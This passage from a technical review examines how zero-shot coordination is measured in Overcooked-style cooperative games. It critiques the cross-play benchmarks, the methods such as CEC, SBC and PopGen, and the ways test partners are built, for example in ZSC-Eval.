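Cross-play scores rose sharply in the three kitchens where they had lagged behind self-play, and no pairing failed completely any more. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor state coverage explains most of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores, and that Overcooked is therefore unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination. They also argue on theoretical grounds that when both cooks can see everything, each can work out a good joint plan from the current state alone, so the two fail only if their plans clash immediately. If the partner walks round the ring the other way, a cook with enough experience can respond to what it sees.

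The figures support a weaker conclusion, because the total gap across the three difficult kitchens fell by only a little over half, from 283 points to 123. The share of the gap that remained was 13% in Forced Coordination, 42% in Counter Circuit and 60% in Coordination Ring.

Even the 60% is hard to interpret, because the added states also made the agents better at the task. Self-play scores in Coordination Ring rose from 214 to 269, and some agents found faster methods that scored about 300. If self-play had stayed at 214, the new cross-play score of 198 would have left a gap of only 16 points instead of 71. The remaining gap may reflect incompatible methods, differences in skill or states that were still missing from the pool.

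A more serious problem is that the added states came from games between the same agents that later served as test partners, so each agent practised in situations its future partners had helped to create. All ten also drew their starting states from one pool, which may have pushed them towards similar habits. Zero-shot coordination requires agents to be trained independently, and these were not. A stricter test would collect states from one group of agents and measure cross-play with another, but Gessler and colleagues scored each group of ten only among themselves.

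Later results from Kang and colleagues support the idea that the gap in Coordination Ring is avoidable. Their method, described below, scored 333 points there in self-play and 316 in cross-play without using states from other runs, so strangers evidently need not lose much through conflicting conventions. The same experiments also show that the measured gap can vary widely between studies. Ordinary self-play had a gap of 246 points in Coordination Ring and 66 in Cramped Room, where Gessler and colleagues had found gaps of 118 and 2. Kang and colleagues trained for three times as many steps and gave their agents a network with memory, and either change may have made the agents more specialised.

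### Hidden recipes in OvercookedV2

Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 so that wide experience of kitchen states would not be enough to coordinate with a new partner. The game hides part of the kitchen, picks the recipe at random and can randomise where the cooks start. If every game started in the same way and every action had a predictable result, two cooks could memorise one fixed sequence of moves and ignore what they see, even with part of the kitchen hidden.

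In the experiments, each cook could see only two squares in each direction. There were two possible recipes, each made from three units of a single ingredient, and a display that only one cook could reach showed which was wanted. A correct dish earned 20 points and a wrong one lost 20. The penalty stops the other cook from profiting by ignoring its partner and delivering the two dishes in turn, a strategy that Gessler and colleagues calculate earns nothing on average.

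The new kitchens come in three classes, each with a simple and a harder version, and differ in how the informed cook can pass on the recipe:

- In Grounded Coordination, the cook can press a button that shows the recipe to its partner, at a cost. This is the Cat-Dog game stretched over a whole shift, since a private code, such as placing an ingredient on a certain counter, costs nothing.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation there is no such button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct. They can use this feedback to settle on a code during the game.
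- In Demo Cook there is neither a button nor feedback. The informed cook can start the dish itself, and the ingredient it puts in the pot shows which recipe is wanted.

In the second class, suppose the informed cook always places an ingredient on the counter, and its partner has to guess whether this means "cook this" or "cook the other one". If the delivery is wrong, the partner reverses its reading and makes no more mistakes. The first delivery then earns 0 on average and every later one earns 20, so strangers need to lose only 20 points per game compared with a practised pair. This works only if one of them changes and the other doesn't. If both react to the mistake, they fail to match again, like the two copying players in the matching game.

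Trained agents lost far more than that. The table gives the scores of ordinary self-play agents with their own partners, then cross-play scores for five methods. The last column, from Chirra and colleagues, is for policies that the language model Claude Fable 5.1 wrote as computer programs.

| Kitchen | Self-play | XP: ordinary | XP: added states | XP: Other-Play | XP: Fictitious Co-Play | XP: Claude Fable 5.1 |
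|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 | 130 |
| Test Time Simple | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 | 172 |
| Test Time Wide | 194 | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 | 218 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 | 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 195 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 | 203 |

In Test Time Simple, ordinary self-play agents scored 145 with their own partners and −81 with unfamiliar ones. A pair that delivered nothing would have scored 0, so these agents served about four more wrong dishes than right ones per game. In recordings, self-play agents used codes such as an ingredient on the middle counter. With an unfamiliar partner, some stopped working and others repeatedly delivered the wrong dish.

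Adding starting states had raised cross-play in the old Counter Circuit from 59 to 140. Here it raised cross-play only from −81 to −55, while self-play rose to 161. The added states helped most in Demo Cook Simple, where cross-play rose from 36 to 112. In that kitchen, an ingredient in the pot has a natural meaning, so an agent can work with an unfamiliar partner without knowing any code. This fits the division into two causes, though the harder Demo Cook kitchen improved by only 20 points.

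Conventions may not be the only reason that adding states failed in the other kitchens. These agents have a memory that starts empty in every game. An added state can put an agent in front of an unfamiliar counter, but it cannot supply the memory of a partner's earlier signals. The method therefore covers unfamiliar states better than unfamiliar histories, and an agent with a limited view depends on both its current state and its history.

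In 2025, Gessler and colleagues took these results as evidence that the field needed new algorithms that adapt during play. By November 2026, results from general-purpose coding agents had made that conclusion out of date. In Test Time Simple, the four models that Chirra and colleagues tested reached cross-play scores between 155 and 172, higher than ordinary self-play agents scored with their own partners. The models had no access to the simulator's source code or any other run's policy. Some of the policies they wrote form a convention with their partner during the game.

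The models may have done well because their training data described these kitchens. Chirra and colleagues checked by asking GPT-6 Astra to name the six layouts, and it got none right. The policies also worked with policies from other model families and in newly designed kitchens. However, separate runs of one language model still share much of their background, so they may choose similar codes for reasons that would not apply to an arbitrary partner. Not every model solved every kitchen, either. In Test Time Wide, Claude Opus 5 scored 209 in self-play but 120 in cross-play.

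### When no convention is left

Methods such as Other-Play prevent agents from learning arbitrary codes, but agents without a code may have nothing to coordinate on. The Other-Play column in the table is consistent with this. Cross-play scores in Test Time Simple rose from −81 to −3, so the agents largely stopped misleading one another, but they still did not cooperate.

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) isolates this problem in the Card Alignment Game. Two players see the same five cards, but in different orders and with different colours, so rules like "pick the left one" or "pick the green one" don't help them coordinate. They have seven steps to point at cards, then each privately picks one, and they score only if the picks match. Players who have only unlearned their private rules match one time in five. People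 would solve this by watching where the other person looks.

Benintendi and colleagues give their agents something similar. At each step, an agent receives a map of the parts of the scene that its partner's network was weighting most heavily. Training rewards the agent for attending to objects that the partner will soon attend to. This method had the best cross-play of those they compared in the card game, in a foraging game and in Demo Cook Simple, the only OvercookedV2 kitchen they tried. But the partner has to supply the map. Agents built in the same way can do this, but a person or another firm's robot would need some substitute, such as eye tracking.

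### Training in many kitchens

If unfamiliar states cause much of the trouble, variety in the environment might prepare an agent for new partners without any variety in its training partners. Jha and colleagues tested this with Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC). A single policy plays with its own copy in a stream of generated environments, and training maximises

E[ J_m(π, π) ], with environment m picked at random,

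where J_m is the return in environment m.

The first experiment used a game in which two players start on opposite sides of a small grid and score while they stand on different green squares. Agents trained by self-play learn a fixed rule, such as "I go up, you go down", and agents from another run may learn the reverse. During CEC training, the starting positions and green squares changed in every game, and the test arrangement never appeared. A player who responded perfectly to a stranger would earn 0.955 of the maximum, because walking to the squares takes three steps. CEC agents from separate runs earned 0.931.

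When Jha and colleagues added a second pair of squares, raising the number of rewarded joint plans from two to four, CEC's score with new partners fell to 0.404. That was still higher than the scores of a population-based method (0.251) and ordinary self-play (0.083). Training in varied environments therefore helped much less when there were more good plans to choose from, as one would expect if it mainly widens an agent's experience and does less to settle which plan to follow.

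For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues built a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, places the pots, onions, plates and serving counters at random, and sometimes rotates the result. It never produced the five standard kitchens themselves. They trained CEC and each method they compared it with for 3 billion steps.

CEC averaged about 131 points in cross-play in these five kitchens, more than ordinary self-play, FCP or E3T, which had all trained there. In Counter Circuit, one self-play agent always went clockwise and another always went anticlockwise, so they struggled together. A CEC agent could work with either. In 100 newly generated kitchens, FCP and E3T scored 0. Training CEC further in a single standard kitchen improved its cross-play there but worsened it in the 100 new ones.

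The advantage also held with human partners. Eighty participants played, forty in Counter Circuit and forty in Coordination Ring. CEC scored higher with them than FCP did. It scored lower than E3T, but participants found it less frustrating and more adaptable, and it collided with them less often.

Jha and colleagues combined varied kitchens with varied partners by adding E3T's randomly acting partners to CEC. The average score in the standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. Learning was much slower, and they suspect that the combination needs larger networks and longer training. The result shows that combining the two kinds of variety does not automatically improve performance, but it does not show that they conflict in principle.

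### New kitchens and new partners together

CEC's agents were tested in new kitchens with familiar wall layouts. In *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) argue that this gives the agent access to the kind of kitchen it will be tested in. Their benchmark does not give the designer this advantage. Agents train in generated kitchens for about 400 million steps and are then scored in the five standard kitchens and 32 others, many of them mirrored, rotated or narrowed versions of one another.

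Most methods failed almost completely. Agents trained in random kitchens averaged 4 points in the five standard kitchens, and two methods that select or edit the more instructive kitchens averaged less than 1. The best method, PAIRED, averaged 13, less than the points for one soup. It uses a second network to design kitchens in which one learner does much better than another, which suggests that the kitchen is difficult but possible. About a quarter of the random kitchens were impossible to work in, so some of the training was wasted.

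Ruhdorfer and colleagues also trained an agent directly in the five standard kitchens, so its results show the effect of new partners in a familiar kitchen. They tested it with eight self-play agents per kitchen, each saved at a low, medium and high level of skill. The figures below are average scores across the five kitchens.

| Agent | With its own copy | With new partners |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in the test kitchens | 217 | 70 |
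| PAIRED, new to the kitchens | 13 | 31 |
| Acts at random | – | 21 |

The agent that knew the kitchens lost two-thirds of its score with new partners. In Coordination Ring, its score fell from 293 to 60. An agent's score can therefore drop sharply even in a kitchen it knows. Some of the drop is due to the partners' lack of skill, since no agent could earn 293 points with them. PAIRED scored higher with new partners than with its own copy because these partners knew the kitchen and could do much of the work. Even an agent acting at random averaged 21 points with them.

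Ruhdorfer and colleagues then retrained CEC and tested it in the 32 additional kitchens, where it averaged 0.46 points, compared with 20 for PAIRED. Their analysis, which they describe as preliminary, suggests that CEC learned to handle new arrangements within the five familiar wall layouts but not kitchens in general. Similarly, training in varied kitchens prepares an agent for a new partner only to the extent that the partner brings about states like those the generator produced.

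### Blocking states to change the partner

Kang and colleagues change the situation in order to obtain different partners. Their method, State-Blocked Coordination (SBC), leaves the kitchen as it is but makes certain states costly for the training partners. If s̃ is a blocked state, α the size of the penalty and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero, a partner that arrives in state s′ receives

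r − α / (distance between s′ and s̃ + ε)

instead of the task reward r. The partner still has to deliver soup, so it learns another way to do it, perhaps by taking a different route. Blocking the place where cooks pick up plates would ruin the partner, so the program gradually stops choosing states whose loss would lower the expected return a great deal.

SBC trains two policies side by side. The first has information about which states are blocked and learns to avoid them while playing with a copy of itself. The second, the ego agent, lacks this information and receives only the ordinary reward. It plays half the time with a copy of itself and half the time with the first policy. Both kinds of partner improved cross-play in Counter Circuit, where the full method scored 168, compared with 69 without the ego agent's own copies and 38 without the partners that avoid blocked states.

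The largest gain came in a game where four players start in the middle of a grid and must each reach a different goal, which they can do in 24 ways. Out of about 1,000 points, self-play agents scored 990 with their own partners and 77 with strangers, FCP scored 987 and 236, and SBC scored 982 and 957. Different assignments of players to goals are real conventions, so SBC does more than prepare the agent for unfamiliar states. But the players can see one another move, so an agent that notices where the others are going can take the remaining goal.

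In Overcooked, SBC had the best cross-play in four kitchens:

| Kitchen | Self-play training | FCP | CEC | SBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |

In the fifth, Asymmetric Advantages, ordinary self-play was slightly ahead, 499 to 493. With 40 human participants, SBC scored highest in all five kitchens. Part of its lead may come from tuning, because Kang and colleagues chose the size of the penalty and the number of blocked states separately for each kitchen, using experiments that measured cross-play, while the competing methods kept their published settings.

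CEC does worse than FCP here in three of the four kitchens, although Jha and colleagues found that CEC did better on average. CEC has to use one policy for every kitchen, while FCP trains a new agent for each, and the two studies also gave FCP very different amounts of training. It is therefore unclear which method is better. All the SBC experiments used games in which every player sees everything, so it is also unclear whether SBC would help when recipes are hidden.

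### Reading a benchmark score

In a game where all players see the whole state, a low cross-play score is weak evidence of conflicting conventions, because the agent may be failing in states it never saw in training, such as one with a plate on a particular counter. A method may raise the score only by exposing the agent to more states, and that improvement may not carry over to tasks with private signals. Adding starting states to training brought cross-play to within 8 points of self-play in Forced Coordination, but left it far below zero in Test Time Simple, which has such signals.

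An agent with a high score can handle the states its test partners produce, but these may cover a narrow range. In Cramped Room, self-play agents score almost the same in cross-play as in self-play, but the published agents that Gessler and colleagues tried there could not cope with a person who left plates lying around. If unfamiliar states are the main risk in deployment, test partners need to be untidy, slow or inefficient in the ways real partners are, but they do not all need different conventions.

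Where one player has information that another needs, a low score is more likely to reflect conflicting conventions than unfamiliar states, especially if the agents do worse than they would by doing nothing. More training partners of the same kind may not help. The designer has to find out which conventions the deployment partners use, give the agents a signal that needs no agreement, or let them learn from feedback during the game. If they learn during the game, the test has to continue past the first delivery so that an agent that learns from its first mistake gets credit for it.

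Conflicting conventions also affect what counts as a good score. In the Button Game, strangers can match the self-play score of 10, so anything less is a fault in the agents. In the Cat-Dog game, a pair of strangers that earns 5 has done as well as it can. Someone who judged both games against a self-play score of 10 would wrongly blame the agents for falling 5 points short in the Cat-Dog game.

An experimenter can often tell whether an unfamiliar state or an incompatible convention is causing a failure by replacing the new partner with a copy of the agent halfway through the game. If the pair still fails, the new partner's convention cannot be the reason, and the agent probably does not know what to do in that state. If the score recovers, the agent could handle the state, and the new partner's behaviour was the problem. The test works best when the whole state is visible. With hidden information,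 the agent may still be acting on what it inferred from the new partner's earlier signals, which its copy will not remember.

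## When test partners resemble training partners

Developers often make an agent's test partners with the same tools that made its training partners. The agent has never played with these test partners, but it may have trained with others much like them. Its score is then higher than it would be with unfamiliar kinds of partner. The ranking of methods can also change, because the test partners may resemble one method's training partners more than another's.

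While building ZSC-Eval, Wang and colleagues reviewed the test partners that Overcooked researchers had used. Apart from human proxies, which require records of human play, the artificial ones are of four kinds:

| Test partners | Why experimenters use them | How they can distort results |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play agents from new seeds | They are cheap and available for any game | They favour methods that trained with self-play agents |
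| Random or untrained agents | They are cheap and unlike most trained partners | They lack skill, so they reward an agent that can do the job alone |
| Hand-written programs | The experimenter controls what they do | They cover only what their author thought of, and are hard to write for complex games |
| Agents trained by rival methods | They are skilled and often adaptable | They may include a method's own training partners |

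### New seeds, familiar behaviour

To compare populations, Wang and colleagues counted events in each agent's games, such as picking up a dish or delivering a soup. They then used principal component analysis to reduce these counts to a few coordinates and plotted the agents. In Counter Circuit and Asymmetric Advantages, MEP populations with different seeds, settings and network designs learned similar behaviour. Wang and colleagues conclude that a self-play pool made for testing is much like the pool that a method such as FCP trains with.

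This may seem to contradict the finding that self-play agents from separate seeds often fail together. A game from Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, shows how both can be true. Two players have to meet at one of four equally good landmarks. Suppose that each self-play run settles on a landmark at random. An agent that trained only with itself knows one landmark, and a partner from a new seed will choose a different one 75% of the time. If the agent trained with k such partners, the chance that a new one chooses a landmark none of them used is

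(3/4)ᵏ,

which is 32% for four partners and about 0.01% for 32. New seeds are therefore a hard test for a self-play agent and an easy one for an agent that trained with a large self-play population. The second agent's high score shows that it has learned the conventions self-play reaches, but not that it can cope with anything else.

Teiletche and colleagues found a weakness of this kind in Overcooked. The self-play and FCP populations mostly fetched onions, so agents that trained with them seldom had to fetch any themselves. When paired with four hand-written partners, these agents put no onions in the pot, and each scored 0 with its worst partner. Most self-play agents from new seeds would probably have fetched onions too, so the fault could have gone unnoticed if they had been the test partners.

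Rankings in ZSC-Eval changed in the direction this argument predicts. HSP and COLE swapped places in Counter Circuit, where HSP came first with people and COLE came first with self-play partners. HSP trains with partners that have their own preferences, while COLE's training partners all pursue the ordinary task reward. In Coordination Ring, COLE rose from fourth with people to second with self-play partners, and HSP fell from third to fourth. The rank correlation between the two kinds of test, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.70 in Coordination Ring and 0.10 in Counter Circuit. These correlations are rough because they compare only five methods.

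Training with partners made the same way as the test partners does not always help. Strouse and colleagues trained their self-play test partners the same way as the training partners of one FCP variant, with the same varied network designs, and changed only the seeds. That variant did no better with these test partners than standard FCP, whose training partners all shared one network design. But both had trained with self-play agents and their old checkpoints, so the comparison provides no evidence about partners from a different source.

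Counts of events also leave out routes and timing, so agents that look alike on a map may still move differently. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared the action probabilities of the eight agents in each population, using states from recorded games. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when all the agents behave identically. Across five kitchens, the divergence averaged 0.309 for FCP's population and 0.336 for MEP's, so the agents did differ.

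However, an average can hide near-duplicates. In Forced Coordination, the two most similar MEP agents were only 0.005 apart, compared with 0.112 for the two most similar FCP agents. If one of those MEP agents were used for training and the other for testing, the nominally new test partner might be almost identical to the training partner. Zhang and colleagues count agents from new seeds as novel partners because the agents never met in training.

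### Random and hand-written partners

An untrained partner contributes little, so the test largely measures how well the ego agent can cook alone. In the Forced Coordination layout, where neither cook can serve a soup alone, even an excellent agent can achieve little with such a partner. Using several untrained partners also adds less variety than one might expect, because although they move differently, the best response to each may be to keep out of its way and make the soup.

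Nor are these partners unfamiliar to every method, since FCP trains with untrained networks too.

Hand-written partners let an experimenter test a particular habit, such as never touching the onions, but they can still resemble the training partners. Sriraman and colleagues wrote their test partners to match the conventions they had seen in their trained population. This suits their purpose of finding out whether an agent can discover the conventions its partner can follow, but it doesn't test whether the agent can handle a convention missing from training.

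Teiletche and colleagues took more care to keep training and testing apart. Their method, PopGen, uses a language model to describe different styles of play and write a program for each, which then serves as a training partner. They specified the test partners in advance without a language model, and never showed them to the models that wrote the training partners. The agent trained with PopGen's partners had the highest average score in each of the four games, although in two of them its lead over CoMeDi was within the variation between runs.

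PopGen's training partners still resemble the test partners, because both are programs written to follow a recognisable style of play. The rival methods used neural networks as training partners, so this similarity may explain part of PopGen's lead. Teiletche and colleagues tested only with artificial partners and say that a study with people is still necessary.

### A method's own partners in the pool

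Researchers comparing several methods can readily use the agents and populations those methods produce as test partners, as the studies that introduced COLE and E3T both did with trained adaptive agents. But this may pair a method's ego agent with the partners it trained with, or even with copies of itself.

Suppose methods M and N are tested with four groups of partners. One group comes from M's training, one from N's, and two from elsewhere.

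| | M's partners | N's partners | Group 3 | Group 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method M | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 125 |
| Method N | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

M wins 125 to 110. If each method's own group is left out, M loses 100 to 110, so its whole lead came from partners it had trained with.

Wang and colleagues warn that leaving out these groups can also be unfair, because the two methods no longer take the same test. M plays with N's partners, and N plays with M's. Suppose that M's partners are hard for any method to work with, and that both methods score 50 with them and 110 with everyone else. Over all four groups, both average 95. When each method's own group is left out, M averages 110 and N averages 90, although the two methods score the same with every group.

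Lucas and Allen's inter-algorithm score leaves out each algorithm's own agents, so each algorithm is tested with a different set of partners. Their one-sided score avoids this problem by pairing every zero-shot method with the same outside agents.

M and N can be compared fairly on groups 3 and 4, where N wins by 110 to 100, but this discards half the partners. If four methods each supply one group, no group is neutral for all of them. The experimenter can then compare only two methods at a time, with different partners for each comparison, and the results may not give a consistent ranking. M could beat N, N could beat a third method, and the third could beat M. One solution is to add partners that resemble no method's training population.

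### A change in how the partners are made

The October 2026 study *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* is an example of this problem. In its game, two players land a spacecraft together. The ego agent controls the main engine and its partner controls the side thrusters, so neither can land alone. For scale, trained agents flying the whole craft alone averaged 286 points, and twenty human beginners averaged 77.

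The experimenters made partners in four ways. The "constrained" partners see the craft with a delay, miss small changes in its speed or tilt, and need time to recover between actions, with limits based on measurements of people. The other three groups came from population-based training, FCP, and joint training, in which two agents learn together. Each of the four methods produced ten ego agents, and each agent played with fifteen test partners from every group, for 96,000 games in total. The test partners were new to the agents, except that each jointly trained agent also played with the partner it had learned with.

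| Training method | Partners made the same way | Partners made other ways | Change | Average over all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained partners | 203.4 | 266.6 | +63.1 | 250.8 |
| Population-based training | 277.9 | 242.9 | −34.9 | 251.7 |
| FCP | 280.1 | 232.6 | −47.6 | 244.4 |
| Joint training | 242.7 | 222.7 | −19.9 | 227.7 |

Population-based training (95% confidence interval −58.3 to −15.8) and FCP (−70.7 to −28.9) clearly lost points when partners were made differently. Joint training's drop could be due to chance. The study concludes that agents from population-based training and FCP depend on how their partners were made, and that agents trained with constrained partners do not.

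However, the constrained partners were the hardest for every agent, which makes the changes difficult to compare. Averaged over all four groups, population-based training leads the constrained method by 0.9 points. When each method's own group is excluded, population-based training trails by 23.7 points, mainly because the constrained method no longer has to play with the hardest partners. With the two groups that neither method trained with, population-based training leads by 4.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Only this last comparison excludes familiar partners and tests both methods with the same groups. The study reports this limitation and concludes that the constrained method performs on par with population-based training and FCP.

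For both population-based training and FCP, more than half of the fall came from the hard, constrained partners, as calculated from the published figures. Agents from population-based training averaged about 193 with constrained partners and 268 with the other two unfamiliar groups. Without the constrained partners, their loss on leaving their own group shrinks from 35 points to 10, and the loss for FCP shrinks from 48 points to about 22.

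The constrained method's agents can serve as a control because they trained with none of the other groups. FCP leads them by about 3.5 points with its own partners but trails them by 4.0 with the two groups that neither had trained with. Familiarity therefore seems to add 7 or 8 points to FCP's score. Population-based training leads the control by 4.9 points with its own partners and by 4.5 with partners new to both, so by this measure it gained almost nothing from familiarity. The evidence that these two methods depend on how their partners were made is much weaker than the drops in score in the table suggest.

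The results show how uniform ordinary test pools can be. In the three conventional groups, the standard deviation of an agent's average score across partners was between 7 and 29 points. Among the constrained partners, it was over 100 for every agent. An experimenter who tested only with conventional partners would have missed most of this variation.

### Measuring the overlap

A more direct approach is to compare the training partners with the test partners. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that reads a record of its last five games with a partner and predicts what the best response to that partner would do. Both sets of partners came from a pool of agents with hidden preferences, such as an aversion to picking up dishes, so the two sets risked overlapping.

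They sampled 10,000 random states in Coordination Ring and compared the partners' action probabilities. The average divergence was 0.3314 between the training and test partners, and 0.2976 between a random policy and the test partners. They conclude that the training partners were less like the test partners than a random policy was.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because a random policy is not the most different partner possible. It gives every action some probability, so it always overlaps with the other partner's policy. With six actions and natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.45 between a random policy and a partner that always makes a definite choice, and 0.69 between two partners that always make definite choices and never agree. Even if those two agreed in a third of all states, they would still be further apart than either is from a random policy. Randomly sampled states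 may also include many that seldom come up in play, where differences between partners hardly matter. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by using states from recorded games.

Partners can act very differently without requiring different responses from an agent. Sarkar and colleagues' cooks, for example, walk different routes but divide the work identically. Jing and colleagues measured how often their hand-written test partners and their trained partners choose different actions. They took the large distances between them by this measure as confirmation that an agent must work out how to play with the new partners instead of relying on having trained with similar ones. But the distances don't show whether an agent has to respond differently.

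Partners with a small average divergence can also require different responses. Two partners might act identically in 99 states out of 100 but turn opposite ways at one junction. Their average divergence would be only 0.007, yet an ego agent that has to turn the opposite way from its partner would need a different response to each. So although the MEP agents that were 0.005 apart are probably near-duplicates, the distance alone does not prove it.

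If the best response to one partner also works well with another, the second partner adds little to the test. In *CooT*, Wang and colleagues paired the training and test partners with one another's best responses, and only the original pairs scored highly. This is stronger evidence than action probabilities that the partners differ. But each best response had trained with only one partner, so it may have failed with others because it met unfamiliar states. An agent trained with all 36 training partners might do better.

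*JaxAHT* reports the same kind of check among its test partners. The original pairs generally did best, but some best responses also worked well with other partners, especially among agents trained by the same standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, so ten such partners may amount to fewer than ten separate tests. *ROTATE* reports a large average gap between original and swapped pairs as evidence that its test partners follow diverse conventions. But this check compares the test partners only with one another, so they could pass it and still closely resemble a method's training partners.

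An experimenter can also repeat the test with different partners to see whether the ranking holds. *CooT* does this in Coordination Ring with three sets of partners, the first chosen for the diversity of their best responses and the other two at random. Behaviour cloning, the simplest method in the comparison, imitates recorded best responses without using earlier games.

| Method | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
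|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 26.2 | 30.8 | 33.8 |
| MEP | 40.3 | 36.6 | 38.1 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 46.5 | 36.1 |
| CooT | 38.3 | 46.0 | 47.3 |

They describe the relative performance as stable, but only behaviour cloning keeps the same rank, last, in all three sets. CooT comes third, then second, then first, while HSP falls from first to third. Each method had only three training runs, and many of the gaps among the top three are small compared with the variation between runs, so the changes in order may be due to chance. None of the sets included partners made in a different way, so even a perfectly stable ranking would have shown only that it did not depend on which of these partners the experimenters chose.

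## Generating test partners from deployment requirements

An experimenter can write down how the deployment partners are likely to behave and build test partners that behave that way, rather than taking them from a training algorithm. ZSC-Eval, the toolkit by Wang and colleagues, does this by describing each kind of partner with a reward function. This assumes that any goal can be expressed as maximising a total reward, an idea known as the reward hypothesis. For example, a cook who hates handling dishes becomes an agent that loses reward whenever it picks one up.

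*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* describes a failure that shows why such partners are useful. In one kitchen, players can serve either onion soup or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are further away. Every partner in an FCP population therefore learned to cook onions, and so did the ego agent. When a person began a tomato soup, the agent added onions, which made the soup worthless. Test partners trained only for the highest score would probably have cooked onions too, so they would not have revealed the fault.

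### From a preference to a partner

For each test partner, ZSC-Eval adds bonuses and penalties to the reward of the game:

r_w(s, a) = r(s, a) + w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + w_mφ_m(s, a).

Here r is the game reward, a stands for the actions of all the players, φⱼ is 1 if event j happens at that step and 0 otherwise, and the weight wⱼ is the bonus or penalty for that event. Each weight has an absolute value of at most B_max, and at most C_max weights are nonzero. In Overcooked, B_max is 20 and C_max is 3. The game reward is included to discourage sabotage, and the limit on the number of nonzero weights excludes strange combinations of preferences.

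Wang and colleagues chose these weights for Overcooked:

| Event | Possible weights |
|---|---|
| Take an onion from the dispenser | −20, 0, 10 |
| Take a dish from the dispenser | −20, 0, 10 |
| Pick up a soup | −20, 0, 5, 10 |
| Put an ingredient in the pot | −20, 0, 3, 10 |
| Deliver a soup | −20, 0 |
| Stand still | −0.1, 0, 0.1 |
| Put an item on a counter, or take one from it | 0 |
| Move | 0 |

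A further setting multiplies the game reward by 1 or 0.1. Suppose a partner has a multiplier of 1 and a weight of −20 on delivering. It earns 20 when the other cook serves a soup but 20 − 20 = 0 when it serves one itself, so it has reason to help with the cooking and leave the serving to the other cook.

The protection against sabotage is weaker when the game reward is scaled to a tenth of its value, because a soup then earns the partner 2 points while taking an onion can earn it 10. Wang and colleagues also discard any candidate that cannot complete a delivery with its best response.

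The program turns a reward function into a partner by training two players together, each with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The first player receives r_w and the second receives only the game reward r. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own behaviour. The first player becomes a candidate test partner. The second learns to maximise game reward with that partner, so it serves as an approximate best response. The program repeats this with other weights and produces up to 194 candidates for a kitchen.

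### Choosing a varied subset

Many of the candidates behave alike, so an average over all of them would mostly reflect the most common behaviour. ZSC-Eval therefore selects a subset. It first counts how often each event occurs in the play of each best response and averages the counts over several games. The resulting list of numbers, θᵢ, describes the best response to partner i. The similarity of two best responses is

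Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ,

which means multiplying the two counts for each event and adding up the products. The diversity of a set of partners, BR-Div, is the determinant of the table of these similarities:

BR-Div = det(K).

For two partners, the determinant is K₁₁K₂₂ − K₁₂². Suppose there are only two events, fetching onions and fetching dishes. If the best responses have the counts (1, 0) and (0, 1), then K₁₁ and K₂₂ are 1 and K₁₂ is 0, so the determinant is 1. If the counts are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), then K₁₁ and K₁₂ are 1 and K₂₂ is 1.01, so the determinant is 0.01. The determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two lists of counts span when drawn as arrows, so it is small when the arrows point in nearly the same direction. For larger sets of partners, it is a squared volume.

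There are about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 10 partners from 194, so the program cannot try them all. It samples subsets with a determinantal point process, which picks each subset with probability proportional to its determinant, and keeps the best one it finds.

Finally, the program adds less skilled partners. For a selected partner, it looks for an earlier version with which the best response scores about half as much as with the finished one. These versions are added after the selection, so they do not affect the determinant. Each ego agent then plays 50 games with each test partner. Two of the kitchens have 30 test partners and the others have 20.

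The determinant increases with the amount of activity as well as with variety. Best responses with the counts (10, 0) and (10, 1) point in almost the same direction, but their determinant is 100 × 101 − 100² = 100, a hundred times that of the completely different pair (1, 0) and (0, 1). A best response may be busy because both cooks are fast or because its partner leaves it all the work. In either case, selection can favour the partner for reasons unrelated to variety.

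*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, an October 2026 study that uses the same kind of selection, divides each event count by the highest count among the candidates. This stops common events from outweighing rare ones, but busy pairs keep their advantage. In the example, the divisors are 10 and 1, and the determinant becomes 1 for the nearly identical pair and 0.01 for the different pair. Scaling each best response's list to the same length would remove this advantage. The different pair would then score 1 and the nearly identical pair about 0.01.

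The number of events also limits how many partners the determinant can compare, because a set with more partners than events always has a determinant of zero, however varied the partners are. The list for Overcooked has 13 events if onions, dishes and soups on counters count separately. In Coordination Ring, Wang and colleagues selected sets of 2 to 15 partners from 176 candidates and found that the determinant rose and then fell as the set grew, with some values at zero. They attribute the zeros to linearly related partners, which are unavoidable when a set has more partners than events.

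### Why the selection looks at best responses

ZSC-Eval compares the best responses because partners who act differently may need the same thing from the ego agent. *Who Needs to Know?* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2023) calls two partners strategically equivalent if they have the same set of best responses. For example, a driver needs to know which side of the road other drivers use, but not where they are going. In a small example game, the ego agent chooses A or B, its partner chooses C, D or E, and both receive the payoff in the table.

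| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

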